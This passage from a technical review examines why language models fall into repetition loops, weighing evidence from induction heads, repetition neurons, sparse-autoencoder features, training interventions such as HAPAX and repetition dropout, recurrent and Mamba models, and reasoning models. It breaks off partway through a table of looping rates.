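Suppression is a fairer test because the researchers did not select the features for the effect of weakening them. Suppressing the features stopped GPT-2 Small from repeating "The Godfather" in answer to one question. But the study did not compare this with suppressing an equal number of common features. On simple factual questions, suppression lowered the score by 0.03 at most. The study also tested ordinary decoding methods. One of these, top-k sampling, draws from only the $k$ most probable tokens and gave GPT-2 Small a score of 0.13 on list questions,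 as low as the best result from suppressing features.

More surprisingly, most of the features stand for names, dates or mathematics. One stands for the name "Tom", another for *Game of Thrones*. Steering with such a feature pushes the model towards the same subject at every step, so the same words recur and the score rises, whether or not the model is in a loop. The lists also depended on the questions, whereas a general mechanism for repetition should appear in every list. In layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, each of the three question sets produced 11 to 13 repetition features, but only two features appeared in all three lists, and both stand for names.

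*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that under one strong steering setting, the model recycled phrases and the variety of its words fell to 35% of the normal level, yet a detector for immediate word loops found none. Other settings left the vocabulary about as varied as before. Studies that use steering to find repetition features need to check for recycled phrases, because word variety alone doesn't distinguish them from a loop.

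*Qwen-Scope* (2026) avoids the circular selection. The researchers collected texts in which a model had fallen into endless repetition without prompting, picked the features whose activation rose most, and then steered the model with them. Amplifying a feature made ordinary text more repetitive, and suppressing it made repetition-prone text less repetitive. This is better evidence that the features affect loops, because the researchers picked them by their response and tested their effect separately.

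The researchers had expected harmful and harmless repetition to involve different features, but found the same ones in both. They decided against training the model to suppress these features, because that might make it worse at repeating text when repetition is correct. The model may therefore have components dedicated to repetition but not specifically to loops. The features would also be shared if they were relays, because a copying signal would pass through them whether or not the copying was wanted.

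### Do the neurons depend on induction heads?

Hiraoka and Inui compared the locations of repetition neurons and induction heads. In Gemma-2B, induction heads were most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18, although the two also shared smaller peaks. In Pythia and LLaMA, the two showed little alignment. This mismatch doesn't count against a link, because the residual stream can carry a signal through several layers before a neuron uses it. The heads only need to come before the neurons, as most of them do in Gemma-2B.

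Stolfo and colleagues tested the link directly in GPT-2 Small by forcing induction heads to attend only to the first token, the usual attention sink. Disabling the strongest head made the confidence-lowering neuron much less active during repeated text. Disabling the top three returned the neuron's activity almost to its level on text without repetition. At least one neuron that responds to repetition therefore gets most of its signal from induction heads. But this neuron restrains copying, so a similar test of neurons that promote loops is still needed.

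#### A chain from heads to neurons

Doan and colleagues base their proposed chain from induction heads to repetition neurons on Llama-3.1-8B's performance on the classification tasks described earlier and on two similar tasks with pairs of words. They disabled the 250 strongest repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers, the top 3% of induction heads, or both. With ten examples in the prompt, disabling the neurons lowered recall on patterned inputs by 38 to 68 percentage points, and disabling the heads lowered it by 53 to 77. Disabling both lowered it by more than 90 points on three of the five tasks.

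In a strict chain, the heads affect the answer only through these neurons. Disabling the neurons completely already blocks the heads' signal, so disabling the heads as well should add nothing, and the joint loss should be no larger than the bigger of the two separate losses. The researchers, however, take the larger joint loss as a sign of a chain.

Two other arrangements would produce an extra loss. In a leaky chain, each ablation blocks only part of the signal. If a fraction $a$ of the signal survives ablating the heads and a fraction $b$ survives ablating the neurons, then a fraction $ab$ survives ablating both. With parallel routes, heads and neurons contribute separately, so their losses add up until no signal is left. The table applies each idea to the measured losses, assuming for simplicity that recall starts at 100% and is proportional to the signal.

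| Task | Neurons disabled | Heads disabled | Both, strict chain | Both, leaky chain | Both, parallel routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (XHXH) | 43 | 77 | 77 | 87 | 100 |
| Recursion (VDDD) | 56 | 77 | 77 | 90 | 100 |
| Centre-embedding (XBVBX) | 68 | 75 | 75 | 92 | 100 |
| Word pairs 1 | 38 | 53 | 53 | 71 | 91 |
| Word pairs 2 | 59 | 63 | 63 | 85 | 100 |

Three observed losses above 90 points would rule out the strict chain if the ablations were complete. They probably weren't, since the researchers disabled only 250 of 458,752 neurons and 3% of the heads. The leaky chain predicts losses close to 90 points on all three letter tasks, and parallel routes predict losses above 90 on every task. Since recall is unlikely to be exactly proportional to the signal, the data aren't enough to distinguish the leaky chain from parallel routes.

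Recall on one class is also a poor measure of how much pattern recognition is left. The task has two labels, so a model that could no longer recognise patterns and guessed at random would still label about half the patterned inputs correctly. Recall close to zero means the model almost always gives the other label or no valid label. Recall on unpatterned inputs tended to rise when the heads or neurons were off, which suggests a growing preference for the "no pattern" label. This preference, rather than a second route for the copying signal, may explain some of the extra recall lost when both were off.

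The joint ablation also involved no looping text, so it provides little evidence about how loops persist. A better test would start from a natural loop, disable the induction heads, and hold the repetition neurons at the activations they had in the intact model. If the loop continued, the heads had been acting through the neurons. But those activations also carry information that originally came from the heads, so this test couldn't show whether the neurons drive the loop themselves. To test that, researchers would have to disable the heads and let the neurons respond on their own. If the neurons were driving the loop, they would remain active and keep it going.

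#### Neurons in the middle layers

Doan and colleagues found that disabling late-layer repetition neurons on looping text reduced the number of loops by up to 40%. Disabling 250 repetition neurons in the middle layers also reduced looping, and recall on patterned inputs fell by only 2 to 7 points, so the model could still recognise patterns in its prompt almost as well as before.

In translation, disabling the middle-layer neurons changed Llama's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by less than one point. Disabling the late-layer neurons lowered it by 4 to 12 points, depending on the languages and the prompt. Disabling late-layer neurons did no comparable damage in Qwen2.5-7B or LLaMA-2-13B, so the advantage of disabling middle-layer neurons instead may be specific to that Llama model.

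The middle-layer result is the best sign in this study that looping and pattern recognition rely on partly different components, which fits the dedicated-component account. But the strongest repetition neurons are concentrated in the late layers, so the 250 middle-layer neurons respond more weakly, and disabling them may be a milder intervention. That could explain some of the difference. Disabling enough neurons in each group to reduce looping by the same amount, rather than disabling equal numbers, would show whether the middle layers offer a better trade-off.

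Even if the difference is real, it would not mean that the middle-layer neurons drive the loops. The classification task requires a single label, whereas a loop requires the model to reproduce a long sequence token by token. Induction heads could support both tasks but act through the middle-layer neurons only during loops. The neurons would then be specific to continuing a repetition but still depend on the heads to determine which tokens are repeated.

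## Models trained to copy less

Şahin and colleagues trained models from scratch with much less incentive to copy, instead of disabling heads in a finished model. If induction heads cause loops, such models should loop less. In two published samples, one of these models wrote ordinary text where a conventionally trained model looped. But the researchers did not count loops, and the training may have taught the model to avoid repetition as well as to copy less.

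### Leaving copyable tokens out of the loss

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, which is high when the model gives little probability to the tokens that actually come next. Şahin and colleagues' method, HAPAX, ignores the loss on tokens that an induction head could have predicted. (The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text.) In a text $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that fits in the context window, it ignores the positions

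$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

A token doesn't count if it has already appeared right after the same token. The model still reads such tokens as context. They made up 31.7% of the training text.

In the lettered example, a b c d e c d e c, the second c counts because "e c" is a new pair. Every later token completes a pair that has already appeared, so it doesn't count. With this mask, the model still learns from the step that returns to an earlier token (onset), but not from the steps that continue the cycle (persistence).

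The main models had 1 billion parameters and used Pythia's training settings. A control model ignored the same number of positions, chosen at random. To test copying, the researchers showed each model 25 random tokens followed by the first 24 again, and asked for the last one. These are the results after 5,000 training steps:

| Positions ignored in training | Copying accuracy | Loss on ordinary text |
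|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| Copyable (HAPAX) | 13.3% | 3.76 |

The control shows that the smaller amount of training signal did not cause the drop in copying. HAPAX training also produced fewer attention heads with high prefix-matching scores. In the conventional model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. In two further pairs of training runs, the counts were 8 and 9 in the conventional models and 1 and 2 in the HAPAX models.

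Some copying came back later in training. At the end, after about 20,000 steps, the HAPAX model's copying accuracy was 66% below the conventional model's. If the conventional model stayed near 94%, the HAPAX model was at about 30%, more than double its accuracy at step 5,000. Near-duplicates may be part of the reason. "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens, so the mask misses a repeat that switches between them. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored tokens similar to earlier ones, left out 52.5% of the text and reduced copying accuracy by 89%.

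Before settling on this method, the researchers tried to suppress induction heads directly. When they penalised the prefix-matching attention pattern, the scores fell but the model still copied, because its heads learned to read the same information from a neighbouring position. When they reset the weights of every head that scored above 0.3, a smaller model developed about three times as many induction heads as it would have otherwise. Training produces copying as long as copying improves predictions. The penalty experiment also shows that a model can copy without the usual attention pattern, so a loop that continues after all high-scoring heads are removed could still involve copying.

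### Do the models still loop?

The experiment closest to a test of loops was a small fluency check. The researchers gave the conventional and HAPAX models the first 20 tokens of various texts and let them write up to 128 more. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then rated 100 samples from each as not fluent, somewhat fluent or fluent. It rated 84% of the conventional model's samples as not fluent, and the researchers observed that the conventional model tended to start repeating itself early.

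The paper reports that the HAPAX model produced somewhat fluent text "70% more times" than the conventional model, which could mean a relative increase of 70% or an increase of 70 percentage points. At most 16% of the conventional model's samples can have received that rating, so the HAPAX model's share would be at most about 27% under the first reading and 86% under the second.

Neither number measures how often the models loop, because a text can be disfluent without looping, and a judge might accept a loop made of grammatical sentences. The published samples are more informative, though there are only two pairs. Given the start of an obituary, the conventional model wrote that the woman had been a beloved member of "the St. Louis" and then repeated "St. Louis" to the end. The HAPAX model wrote a life story in which she belonged to three professional sports teams. It used the name "Boston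 Celtics" twice without looping. In the other pair, the conventional model alternated between two nearly identical sentences about being a resident of Pinnacle, and the HAPAX model described a trade association.

As in the lettered example, the basic induction circuit can't have started the obituary loop, because "Louis" hadn't appeared earlier when the model followed it with a second "St." Even so, the samples slightly support the copying account, because they suggest that a model with weaker copying can continue without looping at a point where its counterpart gets stuck in a loop. The team has published the models' weights, so it would be easy to count loops properly, using a few thousand ordinary prompts, greedy decoding and Mahaut and Franzon's definition of a loop.

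### Weaker copying or learned avoidance

Even a large drop in loops would be hard to interpret, because HAPAX does more than remove the reward for copying. Suppose the current token has occurred before, and let $S$ be the set of tokens that followed it. If the next token is in $S$, the position doesn't count. At every position that does count, copying would therefore have given the wrong answer. If $p(w)$ is the true chance that token $w$ comes next in human text, and $p(S)$ is the total chance of the tokens in $S$, the prediction that minimises the HAPAX loss is

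$$q(w) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w \in S,\\[4pt] \dfrac{p(w)}{1-p(S)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the *Harry Potter* passage, suppose each name is one token and "Dursley" is the only word that has followed "Mrs" so far. If the true chances after the next "Mrs" are 0.6 for "Dursley" and 0.1 for "Potter", the best prediction under HAPAX is 0 for "Dursley" and 0.25 for "Potter". The HAPAX models predicted words that can't be copied better than the conventional model did, but some of this advantage is therefore automatic, because a model can gain it merely by ruling out the copyable word.

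A model that followed this rule perfectly would never write the same pair of tokens twice. Every loop repeats pairs, so the model could not loop, whether loops in conventional models come from induction heads, repetition neurons or a fallback. The absence of loops would then show only that the model had learned to avoid them.

To follow the rule, a model has to determine what is in $S$ by finding earlier occurrences of the current token and checking what came next. This is prefix matching, but it is used to lower a token's logit instead of raising it. Şahin and colleagues found signs of this in the HAPAX model. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six suppressed the token that an induction head would copy, compared with two in the conventional model. The HAPAX model also became worse at continuing repeated passages of natural text as training went on, which the researchers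 interpret as active suppression.

The real model's avoidance of repetition is far from perfect, as the repeated "Boston Celtics" shows. But even imperfect avoidance could reduce looping, so rare loops in a HAPAX model would be only weak evidence for the copying account. Frequent loops would be strong evidence against it, especially in the stricter version of the model, which copies very little.

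Disabling the suppressing heads in the finished HAPAX model would help separate the two explanations. If loops returned, the model had been suppressing them, and if they stayed rare, weak copying would be the more likely reason. Another option is to train with a mask that ignores every position where the current token has occurred before, whatever comes next. Training would then neither reward nor punish copying, but the mask would leave out much more than 31.7% of the text, because most words in a long text follow a word that has already occurred.

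HAPAX still trains the model to repeat words in new contexts. When a word reappears after a different word than before, it counts towards the loss, because the basic induction circuit could not have predicted it. The model still learns, for example, that a text about sinks will mention sinks again. Loops also begin with a return to an earlier word, so HAPAX may do more to stop loops from continuing than to stop them from starting. Yan and colleagues found that repeated exposure to a token made it more probable even when the token before it was different each time, and HAPAX does not discourage that effect.

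HAPAX training does not remove every kind of copying. Other researchers have identified concept heads, which copy a word's meaning rather than its exact tokens. These developed about equally well in the HAPAX and conventional models, so a HAPAX model might still keep paraphrasing the same idea.

### Repetition before attention is useful

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) found that small transformers repeat themselves before any induction heads exist, which suggests that loops don't need those heads. Their main model had one layer and one attention head, so it could not contain the usual induction circuit, which needs two layers. The model was given 16 random numbers and had to output the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17.

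In correct answers to this task, about 6% of numbers repeat the one before. Within roughly 50 training steps, about 80% of the numbers in the model's outputs did. The repetition then declined as the head learned which numbers to attend to, well before the model suddenly mastered the task.

Multiplying the attention paid to the useful positions by 10 from the start of training made the outputs less repetitive and sped up learning. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the repetition. A new model given the finished model's attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token) learned quickly without a repetitive phase. Giving it the finished model's feed-forward layer instead made little difference.

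During the repetitive phase, the model's internal vectors at different output positions collapsed toward a single direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means exactly the same direction). The output layer turns nearly identical vectors into nearly identical scores, so the same token tends to score highest at every position. This explains the repetition without requiring any component to look up an earlier output and copy it.

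Repetitive training data can't be the whole explanation either. In a related task, the correct answer never contained the same number twice in a row. The model did not learn to repeat numbers back to back, but early in training each answer still contained only a few different numbers. Gopalani and Hu suggest that repetitive outputs are easy to learn. When the task was to write one number over and over, the loss fell without the usual plateau.

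This is the best evidence for an earlier cause, and it fits the fallback account well. The model repeats itself while its attention supplies nothing useful, and it stops sooner when researchers supply the right information. But the explanation works best for one-token loops. A model repeating a 25-token sentence has to produce different tokens at different points in the cycle, which it can't do if its vectors are the same everywhere.

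Gopalani and Hu also looked at early versions of four Pythia models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They asked each model 100 science questions and had it generate eight tokens per answer. The average similarity between the vectors was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. For many questions the greedy output was a single repeated token, such as a line break, but they gave no repetition rate. Eight tokens are also too few to reveal a loop of average length.

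The timing does support a cause earlier than induction heads. Each Pythia training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would fall between about steps 1,200 and 2,400. The vectors in Pythia became similar long before step 1,200. This fits Mahaut and Franzon's report that natural repetition appears early in Pythia's training.

In OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the similarity was still about 0.93 at step 150 but fell to 0.43 by step 600. If Pythia recovers in the same way, the collapse explains why a model repeats itself early in training, but something else must cause the loops in a fully trained model.

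### Repetition in the training text

Before researchers began to suppress induction heads during training, they had already linked loops to repetitive training text. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, sorted the documents in each of five datasets by how repetitive they were, divided them into six equal parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Their measure was the share of word pairs that repeat an earlier pair in the same text:

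$$\text{rep-2} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different pairs}}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

Within each dataset, models trained on more repetitive text generated more repetitive text. Their output contained more than ten times as much repetition as their training text.

The correlation fits the copying account. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider found that whether induction heads form depends strongly on how often pairs of tokens recur in the training text and how reliably the first token of a pair predicts the second. More repetitive text should therefore produce stronger induction heads, which could produce more loops. But a model could also learn from the same text that some kinds of document are repetitive, and reproduce that repetition without relying on induction heads. Li and colleagues did not examine the heads, so their result is compatible with both explanations.

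They also ran an experiment that comes closer to testing copying. During training, they hid repeated words from the attention layers 60% of the time, a method they call repetition dropout. In a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. No words were hidden when the models generated text with greedy decoding.

| Training on Wikitext-103 | Repeated pairs in output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
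| Ordinary | 47.1% | 22.0 |
| Random words hidden | 38.3% | 23.5 |
| Repeated words hidden | 9.8% | 28.3 |
| *Human text* | *3.6%* | |

Results on legal documents and web pages followed the same pattern. The researchers also report that models trained with repetition dropout sometimes repeated a phrase but did not fall into the endless loops common in ordinary GPT-2.

This experiment is older than HAPAX and uses smaller models, but it avoids HAPAX's main weakness. Repeated words still count towards the loss, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid them. The model only has fewer chances to learn to predict them by looking back. The large drop in repetition therefore favours the copying account, which holds that loops depend on learning to use earlier copies.

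The result doesn't show that induction heads specifically use the repeated words, because those words were hidden from every attention head, including any that might signal to repetition neurons that a text is repeating. Hiding repeated words also raised perplexity much more than hiding random ones, so the control did not match the general damage to the model. Still, that damage seems unlikely to explain the result, since weaker models usually loop more.

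Li and colleagues also revise the theory that high-inflow words cause loops. Fu and colleagues had reduced repetition by merging pairs of such words into single tokens. When Li and colleagues merged all the high-inflow pairs, the share of repeated pairs fell from 47.1% to 41.9%. Merging only the pairs that repeat within a text worked almost as well, lowering the share to 43.6%, although it affected about a quarter as many words. Merging an equal number of random high-inflow pairs raised the share to 52.4%. The reduction seems to come from removing repetition from the training text, rather than from removing high-inflow words.

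Experiments with Llama-2-7B extended the argument to larger models by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on new data. Before fine-tuning, 47.8% of the word pairs in the model's output were repeats. That share fell to 15.1% after training on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with 5.5% repeats, and rose to 54.1% after training on instructions made from Wikipedia text, with 10.3% repeats. But the two datasets differ in much more than repetition, and Alpaca could also have taught the model to give an answer and stop.

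#### Seeing the same document many times

Training data can also be repetitive because the same documents recur during training, which has nearly the opposite effect on copying. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small set of documents repeated many times. In the worst case, with only 3% of the training tokens coming from repeated documents, a model predicted copied text only as well as a normal model one third its size. On ordinary text, the damage was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15%. Prefix-matching scores also degraded more than general performance.

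The researchers suggest that memorising the recurring documents uses up capacity that would otherwise go to general skills such as copying. To measure the effect on copying, they showed models up to 11 copies of the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* in a row. Most models predicted each new copy better than the last. The worst-affected two-layer models did not improve, so they lacked the self-reinforcement that usually accompanies loops.

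These models would be useful for testing the copying account because they copy weakly even though their training didn't penalize repetition. If they loop as often as normal models, copying can't be essential to looping. Hernandez and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text but didn't examine the text they generated. Their result therefore links induction heads to self-reinforcement but doesn't show whether either causes natural loops.

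### Penalising repeated sentences

Other researchers have tried to train loops away without changing the original training data. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model with a method called DITTO. They took sentences from the training text, repeated each one until it filled the context window, and penalised the model for finding the copies too predictable. If $P_n$ is the probability of a token in the $n$-th copy, the penalty is

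$$-\log\bigl(1 - |P_n - \lambda P_{n-1}|\bigr).$$

The loss is zero when $P_n = \lambda P_{n-1}$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value used for open-ended text, a token's probability should fall from 0.8 in one copy to 0.4 in the next and 0.2 in the one after. Half of the fine-tuning was ordinary training, so that the model would still learn to repeat names and set phrases where appropriate.

Under greedy decoding, the share of repeated sentences fell from 14.5% to 2.9%, and the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44% to 22%. Perplexity improved slightly. When given repeated sentences, the model now assigned each copy a lower probability than the one before, instead of a higher one.

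DITTO seems to reduce repetition of whole sentences better than repetition of short phrases, as one would expect from its training examples. In Li and colleagues' comparison using GPT-2, it lowered the share of repeated four-word sequences only from 33% to 28%.

Xu and colleagues also tested ScaleGrad, which trains a model to favour words that have not yet appeared in the text. It reduced repeated sentences to 5.2%, but the probability of a repeated sentence still rose with every copy. ScaleGrad therefore probably prevents many loops from starting without changing the process that sustains them. DITTO trains the model on text that is already repeating, so that the probability falls with each copy instead.

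Both results fit the copying explanation, but they would also fit loops driven by repetition neurons. DITTO could have weakened the induction heads, strengthened heads that suppress copying, or changed a later layer that responds to repetition. Measuring the heads' copying scores before and after fine-tuning would help show which happened.

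## Loops in models without attention heads

The copying account includes the claim that loops depend on induction heads and the broader claim that they depend on matching and copying, whichever components do it. These claims are hard to separate in a transformer. A model without attention has no induction heads, so if it loops, loops can't depend on induction heads in language models in general. The model could still be looping by matching and copying, because other kinds of network can learn to do that too.

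### Loops before transformers

Recurrent networks, which transformers largely replaced, read a text one token at a time and keep a single state of fixed size. In the simplest version, the state $h_t$ after token $x_t$ is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{xh}x_t),$$

where the two $W$ matrices hold learned weights and tanh squashes each entry to between −1 and 1. The network predicts the next token from $h_t$ and can't look back at earlier positions.

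Recurrent networks without attention heads also loop. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy (2015) trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate update rule, to write one character at a time, using about a million characters of Paul Graham's essays. When Karpathy made it choose the most likely character almost every time, it wrote "is that they were all the same thing that was a startup" over and over. With characters as tokens, this is a loop with $n = 56$.

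The phrase contains "that" twice, followed once by "they" and once by "was", so the network was using more than the last word, but it may not have been copying. If its state depended almost entirely on the last few dozen characters, writing the same few dozen characters twice would bring it back to nearly the same state, and it would continue in the same way. It would then loop because its state held too little information to distinguish the second pass from the first, whereas copying depends on retaining the first pass. The probabilities of the repeated characters could distinguish these explanations, since they should rise from cycle to cycle with copying and stay about the same otherwise, but Karpathy published only the text.

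*Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) measured how often recurrent networks produced text that didn't end. The networks continued ten-token openings from Wikipedia using greedy decoding. After 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence, 12% of texts from the simple network had not ended, compared with 1.5% from LSTMs. Text that doesn't end isn't necessarily looping, but one published sample repeats "The One" again and again. The simple network's higher rate would fit loops caused by poor memory, although the rate varied a lot between training runs.

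GPT-2 failed to end 38% of its texts. This is weak evidence that attention makes the problem worse, because the comparison with the recurrent networks is unfair. GPT-2 had a limit of only 500 tokens and was trained on whole lines of Wikipedia text, whereas the recurrent networks were trained on single sentences and so were more likely to stop early.

A network that Welleck and colleagues designed for a proof shows that self-reinforcement doesn't require matching either. Its state has one entry for each word. When the network writes a word, it adds 1 to that word's entry before applying tanh, then adds the result to the word's logit. If an entry starts at 0 and its word keeps recurring, the entry rises to 0.76, then 0.94, then 0.96. If nothing else favours one word over another, greedy decoding repeats the first word forever. The network keeps a fading count of each word but no record of which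 word followed which, so it can't match the current word to an earlier occurrence and copy what came next.

### How a fixed-size state can copy

A transformer can copy because it keeps a separate vector for every position and searches them. A model with a fixed-size state has to store the useful associations as it reads. One way is to give each token two vectors, a key $k$ and a value $v$, and to keep a matrix $S$ as the state. Whenever token $y$ follows token $x$, the model adds $v_y k_x^\top$ to $S$. To find out what followed the current token $z$, it computes

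$$S k_z = \sum_{(x,y)} v_y\,(k_x \cdot k_z),$$

where the sum covers all the pairs read so far. If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, every term disappears except those in which $x = z$. After a b c d e c d e, the query "e" therefore returns the value of c. This is the same match and copy that an induction head performs, without a search through earlier positions.

The matrix can hold only as many perpendicular keys as it has columns. With more keys than that, some overlap and the stored pairs interfere, so a model reading a long text has to let old pairs fade. Suppose each step multiplies the old state by 0.95. In a loop of 10 tokens, the stored signal for the next token has a strength of 0.63 after one match and 1.01 after two, and levels off at 1.57. In a loop of 25 tokens, it starts at 0.29 and never exceeds 0.41. Even this simple memory reinforces a loop over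 the first few cycles, and it reinforces short loops more strongly.

### The induction circuit in Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a newer design that also carries a fixed-size state from token to token. In simplified form, each layer updates its state by

$$h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the layer's input at position $i$ after some local mixing, $F_a$ controls how much of each entry to keep and $F_b$ what to add. Because both depend on the input, Mamba can keep some information much longer than the fixed 0.95 rule would.

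Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced how Mamba uses this state for induction. They compared a version with 130 million parameters to Pythia-160M, which had the same tokenizer and the same training data, a large text collection called the Pile. Their test sequences had the form A B … A, with random tokens, so that the right continuation was B. The circuit works in three steps:

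1. A short convolution, which mixes each position with the three before it, brings A and B together.
2. The model writes the pair into the state of layer 17. It does so one token late, when it reads the token after B.
3. When A appears again, it queries the state and raises the logit of B.

To test the state's role, they replaced it just before the second A with the state from a run in which a different token had followed the first A. At layer 17, this lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10. A drop of 8 cuts the odds of B by a factor of about 3,000. The effect was about as large with 128 tokens between the two A's as with 8, so the fading in the 0.95 example does not appear in the real model over this range. Replacing the state in any other layer lowered the logit by about 2 at most.

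This is strong evidence that a model without attention heads can learn to match and copy. However, Wang and colleagues tested only one small Mamba model, on random sequences, and they describe their comparison with the transformer circuit as qualitative. Larger models seem to use repeats well too. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares an 8-billion-parameter transformer from NVIDIA with a similarly sized Mamba-2 model that has no attention layers. The gap between their prediction errors changed by only 0.018 nats between repeated single tokens and repeated 16-token sequences. If Mamba-2 were unable to use long repeats, the gap should have grown much larger in the transformer's favor.

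*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba needs longer contexts than transformers before induction emerges. Its evidence is that Mamba's states become similar at matching positions in repeated sequences. That is weaker evidence of copying, because a network that forgets older tokens would also reach similar states whenever the same tokens recurred.

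None of these three experiments involved text that Mamba generated freely. They show that Mamba has the means to sustain a loop by copying, but not how often it loops or whether copying causes those loops.

### One-token loops in 17 models

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* offers a comparison across designs. Nicolás Vera Zúñiga ran 17 trained models greedily from 96 random pairs of tokens, letting each model see only the last two tokens at every step:

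$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x\; p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t).$$

The main measure was the share of starts that ended in a single repeating token. In eight models from seven families, this share was at least 33%, and many of the starts led to the same token. Seven of the 17 models allow a closer comparison because they were trained on the Pile and fall into two groups of similar size.

| Model | Design | Starts ending in a self-repeating token | Starts reaching the most common endpoint | That endpoint |
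|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Transformer | 46% | 45% | line break |
| RWKV-430M | Recurrent | 1% | 52% | "time" |
| Mamba-370M | State-space | 1% | 82% | "first" |
| Pythia-160M | Transformer | 43% | 43% | line break |
| GPT-Neo-125M | Transformer | 5% | 46% | "side" |
| RWKV-169M | Recurrent | 0% | 47% | line break |
| Mamba-130M | State-space | 0% | 57% | "The" |

GPT-Neo is a transformer, but its larger versions, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, also scored below 5%. All four Pythia models in the census, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, scored above 36%. Without GPT-Neo, the table would suggest that attention causes one-token loops. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) had treated a similar gap between RWKV and transformers as an effect of architecture.

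#### What copying could contribute

Prefix matching can't explain how a run arrives at the repeating token. In the lettered example, the context contains only A B, so there is no earlier B to match.

An induction head could help continue a repetition once the visible text is A A. The second A's position stores the information that the previous token was A, which matches the current token, so the head can attend to that position and make a third A more probable. Pythia-160M and RWKV-169M differ at this step. Both reach a line break from nearly half the starts, but only Pythia then repeats it.

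Wang and colleagues also compared the induction circuits of Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Both models can match and copy, but Pythia ends in a self-repeating token from 43% of starts and Mamba from none. The delay in Mamba's circuit might explain this difference. Mamba stores the pair "A followed by A" only when it reads the token after the second A, and with only two tokens in view, it has not yet read that token. Pythia could therefore use induction to continue A A, while Mamba's circuit, as traced, could not.

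GPT-Neo is a problem for this explanation. It is a transformer with more than one layer, so it should have induction heads that can continue A A with another A, but it seldom does this. Its induction heads might be too weak on such short inputs, or Pythia might continue the line breaks for a reason unrelated to induction, such as how blank lines appeared in its training examples. The model families also differ in training schedule and data order. Disabling Pythia's induction heads when the input contains two line breaks would show whether it needs them to produce a third.

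#### Low scores do not mean few loops

Any model that sees only the last two tokens and decodes greedily must eventually cycle, for the same reason that a decoder using only the last token must. The census counts only one-token cycles, and its lowest class includes both longer cycles and runs that hadn't yet settled. Mamba-370M reached "first" from 82% of starts, so many of its runs may have ended in a longer cycle containing that word.

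The scores also depend heavily on the text in the model's context. One-token endings vanished in most of the models that Vera Zúñiga tested with 16 tokens of context, and adding text before the two tokens could raise or lower the scores by a large amount. The same nine-token fragment of a table of contents raised the score of Falcon3-1B from 21% to 98% and lowered that of a Pythia-410M model from 43% to 2%, close to the scores of RWKV and Mamba without the fragment. The gap between Pythia and Mamba may therefore exist only for very short inputs.

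Attention sinks do not explain these shifts. When a beginning-of-text marker replaced an ordinary token at the start, the change in attention to that position predicted the direction of the shift in only two of five models. Random starting pairs do not explain the shifts either, because prefixes had similar effects with pairs from real text.

The census can't replace a count of loops in generated text, because Vera Zúñiga did not test how the two are related. Counting loops in text that Mamba generates with its full context available would be more informative, especially if researchers then intervened on the loops. They could replace the layer-17 state just before a looping Mamba model generates its next token, using a state from a text in which a different token followed the earlier match. If the model then generated that different token, matching and copying had been sustaining the loop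 without attention heads.

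## Loops in reasoning models

So far, a loop has meant a repeated sequence of tokens. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, can also keep returning to the same step in different words. A search for repeated text would miss this loop of decisions until the wording repeats too. It's less clear that copying, which can explain repeated words, can also explain repeated decisions.

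*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed solution that contains both kinds of loop. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model, was counting eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. It made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started again and made the same mistake several more times, with some variation in wording, before it got out of the loop. Later, while looking for three digits that add up to 17, it began repeating "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no" and never stopped.

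### Which models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Low temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding. They counted an answer as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens occurred at least 20 times.

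| Model | Looping answers at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
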